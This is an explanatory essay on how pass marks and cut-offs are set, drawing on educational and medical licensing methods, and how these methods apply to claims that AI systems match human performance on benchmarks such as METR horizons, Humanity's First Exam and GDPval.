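1. Choose judges who know both the subject and the candidates. Ten to fifteen is usual.
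2. Have them agree on what a minimally competent candidate is like. This is someone whose skills are only just good enough.
3. Ask each judge to estimate, for every question, the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 of these candidates and estimate how many would get it right.
4. Where the estimates differ widely, ask the highest and lowest judges to explain themselves, and let everyone revise.
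5. Add up each judge's estimates and average the totals.

Here is an invented panel of three judges with a four-question test.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.6 |
| Cut-off | 75% | 65% | 55% | 65% |

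The panel expects a minimally competent candidate to get 2.6 questions out of 4 right, so the cut-off is 65%. If the panel is correct, about half of such candidates will pass, because their scores will typically fall a little above or below 65%.

The three judges behind the 65% cut-off disagreed considerably. Their individual cut-offs have a standard deviation of 10 points, which Ricker uses as the standard error of the final cut-off. The more usual formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of judges, which gives about 6 points for three judges and about 3 for thirteen with the same standard deviation. Cizek passes on a warning that this formula assumes judges are picked independently and at random, which is rarely true of panels.

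It is also doubtful whether judges can make these estimates. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate the chance that a barely acceptable person would answer each question correctly. Zieky and Perie therefore advise showing the judges how real people did on the questions, usually after a first round of estimates. They argue that every cut-off ultimately depends on what people can do. No judge would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because judges know nobody can.

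### Bookmark, contrasting groups and Hofstee

In the bookmark method, which dates from the mid-1990s, judges get a booklet of questions ordered from easiest to hardest, based on how earlier test-takers did. Each judge puts a bookmark at the first question that a minimally competent candidate isn't likely to answer correctly. The method's developers defined "likely" as a chance of at least 67%.

A statistical model turns the bookmark into a score. In the simplest one, the chance of a correct answer is

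p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. Suppose a test has five questions with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a judge thinks the candidate can manage the first three. Setting p to 2/3 for the third question gives θ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Someone with that ability has chances of about 0.94, 0.84, 0.67, 0.42 and 0.21 on the five questions, which add up to 3.1 correct answers and a cut-off of 62%.

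The questions in the booklet are ordered by how difficult people find them. A person who can answer the third question can nearly always answer the first, but the GPQA results suggest that this need not be true of a model. A model could therefore reach 62% without being able to do what the judges had in mind.

The contrasting-groups method relies on judgments about people instead of questions. Teachers or supervisors who know the test-takers' work, but not their scores, sort them into competent and not competent. The share judged competent will rise from a minority at low scores to a majority at high scores. If passing someone who isn't competent is as bad as failing someone who is, the cut-off goes at the score where half are judged competent.

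Zieky and Perie prefer this method when suitable judges are available, partly because it shows how often each error will occur. It needs many people, ideally at least 100 in each group. The supervisors also have to judge only the skill that the test measures, ignoring things like punctuality. The method could suit AI well, since specialists can grade a system's actual work without knowing its test score. However, it would be difficult to find enough distinct systems, because versions of the same model are too similar to count as separate candidates.

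In Willem Hofstee's method, from the early 1980s, judges set four limits: the lowest and highest cut-offs they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. If they choose 60 and 70 for the cut-off and 10% and 30% for the failure rate, a straight line runs from (60, 30%) to (70, 10%) on a graph of failure rate against cut-off. A curve on the same graph shows the share of real candidates who would fail at each cut-off. The chosen cut-off is where the line and the curve cross.

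If candidates' scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, the lines cross at about 66, and 18% fail. If the next year's candidates average only 70, they cross at 63, and 24% fail. The pass mark has fallen by three points because the candidates were weaker, even though the judges haven't changed their minds. This is a sensible compromise for an exam whose difficulty may have changed by accident. For a claim about AI, though, the curve must come from people's scores. If it came from recent models' scores, the "human-level" cut-off would tend to rise with each new generation.

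### How the costs of error move the line

Some competent people score badly and some incompetent people score well, so almost any cut-off will produce both false passes and false fails. Raising the cut-off reduces false passes but increases false fails, and lowering it does the opposite.

Take two equally large groups whose scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 10. The competent group averages 75 and the other group averages 55. Let k be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail. Raising the cut-off slightly from c turns some false passes into correct fails, and turns some correct passes into false fails. It is worth doing as long as the savings exceed the new costs, so the best cut-off is where they are equal:

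k × n(c) = m(c)

Here m(c) and n(c) are the heights of the competent and not-competent curves at c. For normal curves with equal spread, the ratio of the heights is

m(c) / n(c) = exp{[(c − 55)² − (c − 75)²] / (2 × 10²)}

The part in square brackets simplifies to 40c − 2,600. Dividing by 200 gives (c − 65)/5. Setting the ratio equal to k and taking logarithms gives (c − 65)/5 = ln k, so

c = 65 + 5 ln k

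If both errors are equally serious, k is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cut-off is 65, halfway between the two means. If a false pass is four times as serious as the other error, ln 4 is about 1.39 and the cut-off rises to about 72.

| False pass costs | Cut-off | Not competent but pass | Competent but fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a false fail | 58 | 38% | 5% |
| The same | 65 | 16% | 16% |
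| Four times a false fail | 72 | 5% | 38% |

With errors weighted in that ratio, a cut-off of 72 is better than one of 65, even though it fails 38% of competent candidates. If each group has 50 people and each false fail counts as 1 unit, the weighted errors total about 28 units at 72 and about 40 at 65.

Zieky and Perie get the same result without the algebra. If a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail, the cut-off belongs at the score where competent people outnumber the others four to one. They also suggest a way to find the ratio when nobody can say how much worse one error is than the other. You imagine 100 candidates, half of them competent, and decide whether to pass them all or fail them all. If you would fail them, you imagine 70 competent and 30 not, and keep adjusting until you can't decide. Someone who can't decide at 80 and 20 considers a false pass four times as bad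 as a false fail.

The mix of candidates affects the best cut-off in the same way as the costs. If there are r candidates who are not competent for each one who is, the formula becomes c = 65 + 5 ln(k × r). With equal costs and r = 4, the best cut-off is again 72. *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, which used school tests in reading and mathematics, found that the results of the contrasting-groups method changed with the ratio of pupils who had mastered the material to those who hadn't. A cut-off that works well for one set of candidates may therefore work poorly for another, even if the test and the costs stay the same.

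### Glass's objection

The derivation assumes that people are either competent or not. Gene Glass, an education researcher, thought that assumption was the real problem. In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), an early version of a paper that started a major dispute when it came out in 1978, he argues that skill runs continuously from none to excellent, with no point at which competence begins. Anyone who names a minimum reading level for being a good parent will soon meet good parents who read less well, and the same goes for a secretary's typing speed. Glass adds that the written driving test usually requires about 90%, and that there is little reason to think the roads would be less safe if it allowed two or three times as many mistakes.

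Glass reviewed six families of methods and concluded that each was "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". Cost calculations are open to the same objection, because someone has to choose k. Copying the pass mark from an existing licensing exam leaves open how the licensing board chose it.

Glass's most striking evidence concerns two older methods. In Nedelsky's, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. In Ebel's, they sort the questions by difficulty and importance, then estimate a success rate for each kind. When eight judges applied both methods to the same 180-question professional exam, Ebel's gave a cut-off of 69% and Nedelsky's gave 46%. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under Ebel's cut-off and 63% under Nedelsky's. Those pass rates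 depend on his assumptions about the scores, including an average of 50%, but the 23-point gap between the cut-offs comes from the judges.

(Nedelsky's method has a known bias. A question with two remaining answers counts as a 50% chance and a question with one counts as 100%, with nothing in between. Cizek cites a suggestion that judges avoid 100%, which pulls the total down.)

James Popham and Ronald Hambleton replied that "arbitrary" can mean either dependent on judgement or capricious, and that a cut-off can be the first without being the second. A judge who sentences a burglar to three years uses her discretion, and nobody thinks three years is the only correct sentence, but she has to give reasons and a higher court can overturn her decision. Cizek similarly compares standard setting, which he defines as properly following a rational set of rules, to due process in law.

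Kane's distinction makes this reply more useful because critics can check two things separately. They can ask whether the performance standard suits its purpose, for instance whether a new doctor needs to know about rare tropical diseases. They can also ask whether people who reach the passing score actually perform to that standard. Neither check produces a uniquely correct number. Richard Jaeger, another specialist in the field, accepted that a right answer doesn't exist "except, perhaps, in the minds of those providing judgment", and Zieky and Perie agree that there are no "true" cut-offs for a perfect panel to discover.

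Another reply was that an arbitrary cut-off is better than none. Dorn, in *Cut scores and democracy*, reads Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven as defending arbitrary cut-offs because they help to improve education, though he wonders whether this reading is fair to them. Glass had already answered this argument with the case of a Florida school district that in 1975 replaced its definition of intellectual disability with one that combined several cut-offs. So many pupils moved into ordinary classes that September that the district soon went back to the old rule. Glass thought it would have been wiser to shift the existing cut-off slightly and see what happened.

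Glass proposed giving up absolute standards and instead judging whether scores are rising or falling. He admitted that this brings the problem back in a milder form, since somebody must decide how large a fall is serious. It also doesn't help a licensing board, which has to decide about one candidate today.

Both sides seem right about different cut-offs. When a decision can't be avoided, a reasoned cut-off is better than an arbitrary one, and people can argue about where to put it by comparing the harm each kind of error would do. But many "human-level" cut-offs aren't used to make a decision. Nobody passes or fails, and nobody could name the harm either kind of error would do. Zieky and Perie point out that if one kind of error does no harm, no cut-off is needed. In those cases Glass's advice is sound, and publishing the system's score beside the distribution of human scores would be more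 informative.

### How far the methods disagree

In 1989, Jaeger collected 12 studies in which panels had used more than one method on the same exam. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) summarises his results. Across 32 exams, the median ratio of the highest cut-off to the lowest was about 1.5, which would be the ratio if one method set the cut-off at 72% and another at 48%.

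The ratio exaggerates the effect of the method because the highest figure divided by the lowest can never be less than 1. It would come out above 1 even if the methods were equally strict and the panels differed only by chance. Bontempo and colleagues therefore made over ninety comparisons, from ten articles, between the Angoff method and others. They found no overall tendency for the others to be stricter or more lenient. One analysis put Nedelsky's method lower and two other methods higher, but most of these differences disappeared when they allowed for variation between studies. Results varied at least as much within the same method as between methods.

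With so few articles, failing to find a difference between the methods is weak evidence that they are equally strict. The variation within methods is more worrying. If it holds up, a developer who reports using "the Angoff method" tells readers little about how strict the cut-off is, because another panel using the same method might have set a quite different one.

In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had the same six professors apply four standard-setting methods to one 250-question exam.

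| Method | Cut-off out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.3 |
| Bookmark | 64.5 |
| Ebel | 62.2 |
| Hofstee | 62.0 |

For the Hofstee method, the professors gave the range of cut-offs they would accept, which came to 52.8 to 70. Their own Angoff cut-off, based on their estimates for each question, was above that range. This is a good reason to compare any Angoff cut-off with the scores of real people before adopting it.

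### The NAEP achievement levels

The longest public argument about cut-offs is over the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren. It reports the share of pupils who reach the Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels.

Glass describes an early attempt to set cut-offs, in which nine judges looked at NAEP questions in citizenship and social studies and said what national success rate would satisfy them. They made over 5,000 judgements in three days. The rates they wanted were generally higher than the rates pupils achieved. The schools may have been doing badly or the panel may have been too hopeful, and there is no way to tell which from the judgements alone.

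The present levels date from the early 1990s. According to NCES's *The Setting of Achievement Levels*, a page from the federal education statistics agency, a modified Angoff process produced the mathematics levels in 1992. The National Academy of Education's *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (1993) evaluated the 1992 levels against outside evidence. Education Week (1993) reports that researchers compared the NAEP results with teachers' ratings of pupils, other tests and statewide assessments in Kentucky. In all but one case, the other evidence put more pupils at each level than NAEP did. The evaluators concluded that the levels were unreasonably high and advised NAEP to drop the method. Defenders of the levels called the analysis flawed.

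The comparison is persuasive but not decisive, because teachers also use judgement in deciding who is "proficient" and may be too generous. But several independent sources supported the same conclusion, and a panel that had simply applied a demanding standard carefully should have been able to explain why.

Later reviews were also critical. The National Research Council called the process "fundamentally flawed" and the levels typically too difficult, according to *NAEP Levels Found To Be Flawed* by FairTest, an advocacy group that welcomed the verdict. The board in charge of NAEP had changed the levels its own panels set for the 1996 science test. A paper from the American Institutes for Research describes the 2009 science results as another "unreasonable" case, after twenty years of improvements to the method.

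In 1994 Congress made the levels provisional. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) quotes the law, which keeps the levels on a trial basis until an official evaluation finds them "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". The public read the results in the meantime, but the levels were still provisional 22 years later, when the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) reviewed them and found that their validity needed more work.

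Defenders also argue, according to the American Institutes for Research, that the levels are useful for following gaps between Black, Hispanic and white pupils, and for comparing the standards that different states set. Comparing state standards this way seems fair, since any fixed line gives a common reference point. Following gaps is riskier, because the size of the reported gap depends heavily on where the line is. Suppose two groups average 60 and 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 55, about 69% of one group and 31% of the other pass, a gap of 38 points. With a cut-off of 75, about 7% and 1% pass, a gap of 6. Comparing two AI systems by how many "human-level" cut-offs each has reached can run into the same problem.

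### A medical licensing pass mark

The Korean medical licensing exam shows that reaching the pass mark can be weak evidence for a developer's claim that a model performs at the level of a doctor.

The written test has a fixed pass mark of 60% (192 out of 320). *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* describes a trial of two replacements, using data from a real sitting. A simplified Angoff method gave a pass mark of 198, and the Hofstee method gave 204. A system that answered 195 questions correctly would pass under the fixed mark but fail under either replacement. The trial's pass marks are better supported than the fixed 60% because they combine the views of specialists who had discussed what a barely competent doctor is like.

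Basing the pass mark on that barely competent doctor is the problem for the claim of human parity. *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, another study of the Korean exam, has its panel estimate how a "marginally competent" licence holder would answer and consider how relevant each question is to a doctor's first day of work. So even a carefully set pass mark represents the weakest newcomer the panel would license and gives no information about the average practising doctor.

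A licensing pass mark exists mainly to prevent false passes, since an incompetent doctor can harm many patients. It can still be fairly low, because almost everyone who sits the exam has already been through medical school. If a false pass does four times as much harm as a false fail and nine in ten candidates are competent, the earlier formula gives a best cut-off of 65 + 5 ln(4/9), or about 61. If AI systems take the same test and only one in ten of them could do the work, the best cut-off rises to 65 + 5 ln 36, or about 83.

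The one-in-ten figure is invented, and so is the assumption that incompetent systems score like incompetent graduates. They may well score higher, since a model can learn the textbook material without examining a patient. In that case even 83 would be too low. The pass mark is also meant for candidates who have had years of supervised training, and a system has had none. The result does support the narrower claim that the system scored above the mark required of new doctors on the written test.

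### A dangerous-capability cut-off

Developers also use cut-offs to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. Suppose a developer announces in a 2026 report that any model scoring 60% or more on a test of practical virology will get those safeguards, because fifteen virologists averaged 60%. The report describes the virologists in line with the STREAM checklist.

Unlike many cut-offs, this one is based on human data, but the report would still need to defend choosing the average. Passing this test means having a dangerous ability, so a false pass leads to restrictions on a harmless model, while a false fail leads to the release of a dangerous one. Suppose the virologists' scores had a standard deviation of 12. About one in five would then score below 50. Any of them could probably give a novice a lot of help, yet a model with the same score would fall more than ten points below the cut-off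 and count as safe. Setting the cut-off at the experts' average therefore guards mostly against false passes, even though false fails are the more worrying error.

A better starting point might be the Angoff standard-setting method with a different borderline candidate. A panel could describe the least capable adviser who would still make a real difference to someone trying to build a weapon, then estimate how that adviser would do on each question. The contrasting-groups method is harder to use because nobody can ethically find out which models would help someone make a real weapon. Trials with harmless substitutes might give some of the same information.

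Zieky and Perie's question about 100 candidates also works here. Imagine 100 models, some of which could help a terrorist, and a developer that has to release all of them or restrict all of them. If it can't decide when 10 are dangerous, it considers a false fail (releasing a dangerous model) nine times as bad as a false pass (restricting a harmless one). Suppose also that dangerous and harmless models are equally common and score like the two groups in the earlier derivation, with averages of 75 and 55. The best cut-off is then 65 − 5 ln 9, or about 54. Fewer than 2% of the dangerous models would go unrestricted, but about 54% of the harmless ones would be restricted.

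A developer might find that many false alarms unacceptable. It loses money when it restricts a harmless model, while other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous one, so it has a reason to choose a cost ratio closer to 1. This is a reason to have someone else choose the ratio, or at least to publish it. If the ratio of nine is right and there are still too many false alarms, the developer needs a test that better separates dangerous models from harmless ones, because moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

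## Deciding whether a score has reached the cut-off

Even a well-placed cut-off can pass the wrong system, because a test contains only a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked. Suppose a system would answer 80% of all questions of some kind correctly, and the cut-off is 85%. A test has 100 of these questions, and they are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't make the next more or less likely. The typical size of the error in the system's score, called the standard error, is

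√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of questions. Here it is 4 points. The system will score 85 or more about 13% of the time, and a developer who tries several times has a better chance still.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching 85% on 100 questions | Chance on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 85% | 57% | 52% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99.9% |

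Someone who wants to avoid false passes on the shorter test could require a score of 92, which a system with a true rate of 85% would reach less than 3% of the time. For a dangerous ability, where false fails are the bigger worry, any score of 79 or more should count as possibly reaching the cut-off. These margins make sense if the 85% refers to true ability. The earlier formula for the harm from errors used observed scores, which already include chance variation, so adding a margin to its result would count the same risk twice.

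Real questions are often not independent. If the 100 questions come in groups of five about the same passage, a system that misreads one passage may lose all five marks. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the multiplier is 3, so the test is only as informative as 33 independent questions. The 80% system would then reach the cut-off about a quarter of the time.

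Leads over other systems need the same caution. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with 122 tasks. If each task were simply right or wrong and both models solved about half, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points. The test gives partial credit and the models did mostly the same tasks, so the margin of error is smaller, but the two averages aren't enough to work out how much smaller. Astra's score also covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which Fable had used a fallback model.

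### When the human score is uncertain too

A model answers 86 of 100 questions correctly. Fifteen people answer the same questions and average 82, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model seems to be ahead by 4 points, but both scores could be off:

- The model's standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100), or 3.5 points.
- The standard error of the human average is 10 / √15, or 2.6 points.
- The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 2.6²), or 4.3 points.

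The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, which runs from about −4.5 to 12.5. The model might be somewhat worse than people or a great deal better. (This calculation ignores the fact that everyone answered the same questions. If the model and the people tend to find the same ones hard, comparing them question by question may narrow the interval.)

Recruiting 60 people instead of 15 only reduces the margin from 8.5 points to about 7.3, because most of the error comes from the limited number of questions. Using 400 questions with the original 15 people reduces it to about 6.1, and making both changes reduces it to about 4.2.

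### "No significant difference" is not parity

Because the interval from −4.5 to 12.5 includes zero, a report could correctly state that the model and the people did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that they are equally good, though readers tend to take it that way. If the model had scored 74, it would be 8 points behind, with an interval from about −18 to 2. That difference wouldn't be significant either, although the model would probably be worse than the people, perhaps much worse.

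A weaker study makes it easier to claim parity from a non-significant result. A developer who tests three people on twenty questions will rarely find a significant difference. Some of the Turing test results have this weakness, including the finding that interrogators did no better than chance against LLaMa in the longer three-party games.

Leaderboards can encourage the same mistake, because a shared rank doesn't show that two models are equally good. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) ranks one model above another only if its entire 95% interval lies above the other's. This is a sensible precaution against reading too much into small leads. But two models that score about 20% on the exam's 2,700 questions have margins of error of about 1.5 points each, so they share a rank unless they are about 3 points apart, while an ordinary significance test would separate them at about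 2.1 points.

Noisy human data can have a similar effect. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a language model can do the work of human data labellers. On one dataset with known correct answers, people were right 94% of the time on average. Nine of the 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. The test passed eight of them and none of the other 36. But if the human labellers hardly agree with each other, a model whose labels carry no information starts to pass too. *AltRA-Test* therefore advises against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2 (perfect agreement is 1).

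### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Medical researchers have long had to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one, and their methods also suit claims of human parity. They start by choosing a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction, or a non-inferiority test to check only whether the data rule out the new drug being worse by more than the margin.

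With a margin of 5 points, the model that scored 86 gets these results.

| Claim | Where the 95% interval must lie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people | Entirely above 0 | Not shown |
| Non-inferior to people | Entirely above −5 | Shown, narrowly |
| Equivalent to people | Entirely between −5 and 5 | Not shown |

Equivalence tests often use a 90% interval, which here runs from about −3 to 11 and gives the same three answers.

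This study could not have shown equivalence, because its margin of error is 8.5 points. Even if the model and the people had scored the same, the interval would have extended beyond 5 points on both sides. A study with 400 questions and 60 people could show equivalence, but only if the two scores were within about a point of each other. Anyone planning to claim equivalence should do this calculation before recruiting people.

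For most jobs non-inferiority is the more useful claim, since an employer won't object to a system that is better than its staff. Equivalence matters when a system is supposed to resemble people, as in the three-party Turing test.

By the 95% interval, the model is non-inferior with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 4. A developer who sees the interval first can choose whichever margin gives the preferred answer, so the developer needs to fix the margin in advance and justify it. The margin could be based on how much worse than average an employee can be before an employer acts.

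### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

Some tests also set a cut-off for how often a system must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which rates software tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. In late 2025, it published these values for two models on its original set of tasks.

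| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was two hours ahead of OpenAI's model by the first standard and five minutes behind by the second. METR explained that Claude's curve was flatter, because it did unusually well on the longer tasks. Neither order is secure, since the 95% interval for Claude's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. (METR has since revised its tasks and its estimates.)

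In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR defends using a 50% success rate mainly on the grounds that it is the least sensitive to small changes in the set of tasks. An estimate for a very high success rate depends on a handful of failures, so adding or removing one task can change it a lot. METR also borrowed the approach from the theory behind the bookmark method. That theory defines a question's difficulty as the level of ability that gives a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

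The curve itself shows why high success rates are hard to measure. It has roughly the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply the curve falls. Claude's two values give a β of about 0.58. Extending the curve to a success rate of 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. Hardly any software tasks are that short, so this figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and one broken task that no model could pass would distort it.

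These are good reasons to use 50% for comparing models or following progress, but they don't make it a suitable standard for delegating work. Someone who gave Claude Opus 4.5 tasks like METR's that take people about five hours should have expected it to fail at about half of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily she could spot the failures and how much harm they would do.

### Humanity's First Exam

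Google DeepMind went much further in November 2026 with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It contains 544 elementary questions about text and images, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original, or seed, question and three variations. A model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.

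The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. If one success in several attempts is enough, they score 100%. Under the 16-answer rule, they average 85.8%, and scores for all 18 models range from 18.6% to 92.4%. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models have improved significantly on the exam over the past six months.

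The rule is extremely strict, so a score of 85.8% on elementary questions is better than it sounds. A person who is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, of families. The same calculation gives 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, based on its single-attempt score of 97.8%, but it scored 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, with almost none in the rest. People's errors probably cluster too, in which case someone who is right 99% of the time would do better than 85%.

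Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the team had four people attempt each seed question once. They averaged 90.8%, and at least three of the four answered correctly on every seed question in the final exam. Faisal gives no human score for the variations or for repeated attempts, so the 85.8% has no measured human equivalent.

If these people found the variations as easy as the seed questions, the 90.8% can be used to estimate roughly what they would have scored under the 16-answer rule. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, they would get 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%. If each person consistently got whole families right or wrong, they would get about 91%. The true figure is probably in between, and the best models are close to the top of that range.

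On single attempts the best models appear to be ahead of people, by 96% to 98% against 90.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the models' scores cover all the questions and the human score only the seeds. But the way the team chose the questions should have favoured people. It dropped any seed that two or more of the four people got wrong, and it kept only those that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four attempts. (This second filter is weaker than it sounds. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of success on every attempt, the question would still have a 64% chance of getting in.)

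The exam shows that leading models still make elementary mistakes, but not that they make more of them than people do. Kelly and colleagues want to know whether a model is reliable enough to work without supervision. That doesn't require a human comparison, because an automated process that needs the right answer every time has the same problem whether or not a person would also have made the mistake.

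The exam handles sampling error well. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the confidence intervals come from redrawing the set of families 10,000 times and checking how much the score changes. Redrawing whole families is right because each family contains four variations of one question, which are not independent. With 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points. Treating all 544 questions as independent would have roughly halved that margin.

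A score for repeated success also doesn't show how often a system succeeds on one attempt. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly five times out of five, according to IBTimes UK. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 91%, if every question was equally hard. The single-attempt rate would matter most to a company that plans to check every answer, while one that plans to check none would rather know how the errors are spread across questions.

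### What a pass rate hides

In *The Problem With "Proficiency"* (2008), the education researcher Andrew Ho criticised the practice of reporting only the share of people or tasks that reached a cut-off. American law at the time judged schools by the percentage of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. Ho argued that this percentage gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends and of gaps between groups, because it depends on how many pupils score near the cut-off.

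Suppose group A averages 55 on a test and group B averages 50. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, so the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Later, everyone in both groups gains 5 points.

| Cut-off | Pass rates before (A, B) | Gap before | Pass rates after (A, B) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69%, 50% | 19 points | 84%, 69% | 15 points |
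| 60 | 31%, 16% | 15 points | 50%, 31% | 19 points |
| 70 | 6.7%, 2.3% | 4 points | 15.9%, 6.7% | 9 points |

The NAEP example showed that the size of a gap depends on the cut-off. In this example, the direction of change also depends on it. The gap has narrowed with a cut-off of 50 and widened with a cut-off of 60, though the difference between the two groups' averages is still 5 points. Ho recommends reporting the whole distribution of scores, since no choice of cut-off fixes the problem.

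Ratios are just as unstable. At a cut-off of 70, group A initially passes almost three times as often as group B, but at 50 it passes only 1.4 times as often. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that Astra passed Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. To pass, a submission must meet every requirement, and any material factual error gives it a score of zero. With such a high standard, a moderate difference in the quality of the work could double the pass rate, so passing twice as often doesn't mean that the work is twice as good. The standard may well be right for legal work, where one invented citation can ruin a document.

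Rules that require repeated success distort trends in the same way, exaggerating some improvements and hiding others. If errors are independent, a model that improves from 97% to 99% on single attempts rises from 61% to 85% when all 16 answers must be correct, while a model that improves from 50% to 70% stays below 1%.

### Comparing the work itself

Another way to judge parity is to compare a system's work directly with a person's. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, does this for 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and supplied their own finished versions. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better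 or the two are about equally good.

GDPval's design avoids several earlier problems, because its tasks resemble the job more than exam questions do and it compares systems with people who do that job. Given their experience, these people are probably better than the average worker, so GDPval is a demanding test of whether a system can replace ordinary staff.

The main score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, which OpenAI described as approaching the quality of experts' work. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

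It is natural to treat 50% as the parity line, but that is too low if there are any ties. If two equally good workers tie in a share t of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, so each wins or ties

(1 − t) / 2 + t = (1 + t) / 2

of the time. With ties in a fifth of comparisons, parity is at 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity than 47.6% suggests. GPT-5.4's 83% is above the line unless about two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win would put parity back at 50%.

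Judging whole pieces of work is also less consistent than marking multiple-choice answers. OpenAI found that its human graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. Graders choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time, leaving ties aside. If one version in each comparison were better and the graders erred independently, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time.

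Errors like these pull every result towards 50%, making a weak system look closer to parity and a strong one less impressive. A system whose work was better in 80% of cases would win about 69% of comparisons, and one whose work was better in 30% would win about 37%. But some disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, since two good editors can prefer different drafts. In that case there is no true result to recover, and 71% is the rate at which experts agree.

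A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. If a system writes slightly better reports than an accountant nine times in ten and invents the figures the other time, it wins 90% of comparisons, but no sensible firm would use it unsupervised. One way to deal with this is to give a zero for material errors, as Harvey LAB-AA does, though this requires agreement on what counts as material.

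In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval is wrong to select fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the most impact, such as chip design and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They have a rival product to promote, but their argument is reasonable if the aim is to follow the most advanced models. For a claim about parity with professionals in general, GDPval's broader selection is better.

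There is less direct evidence for the newest models than for the older ones. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves open whether it meets the standard for economic work in OpenAI's definition of AGI. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI used GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. The model scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor.

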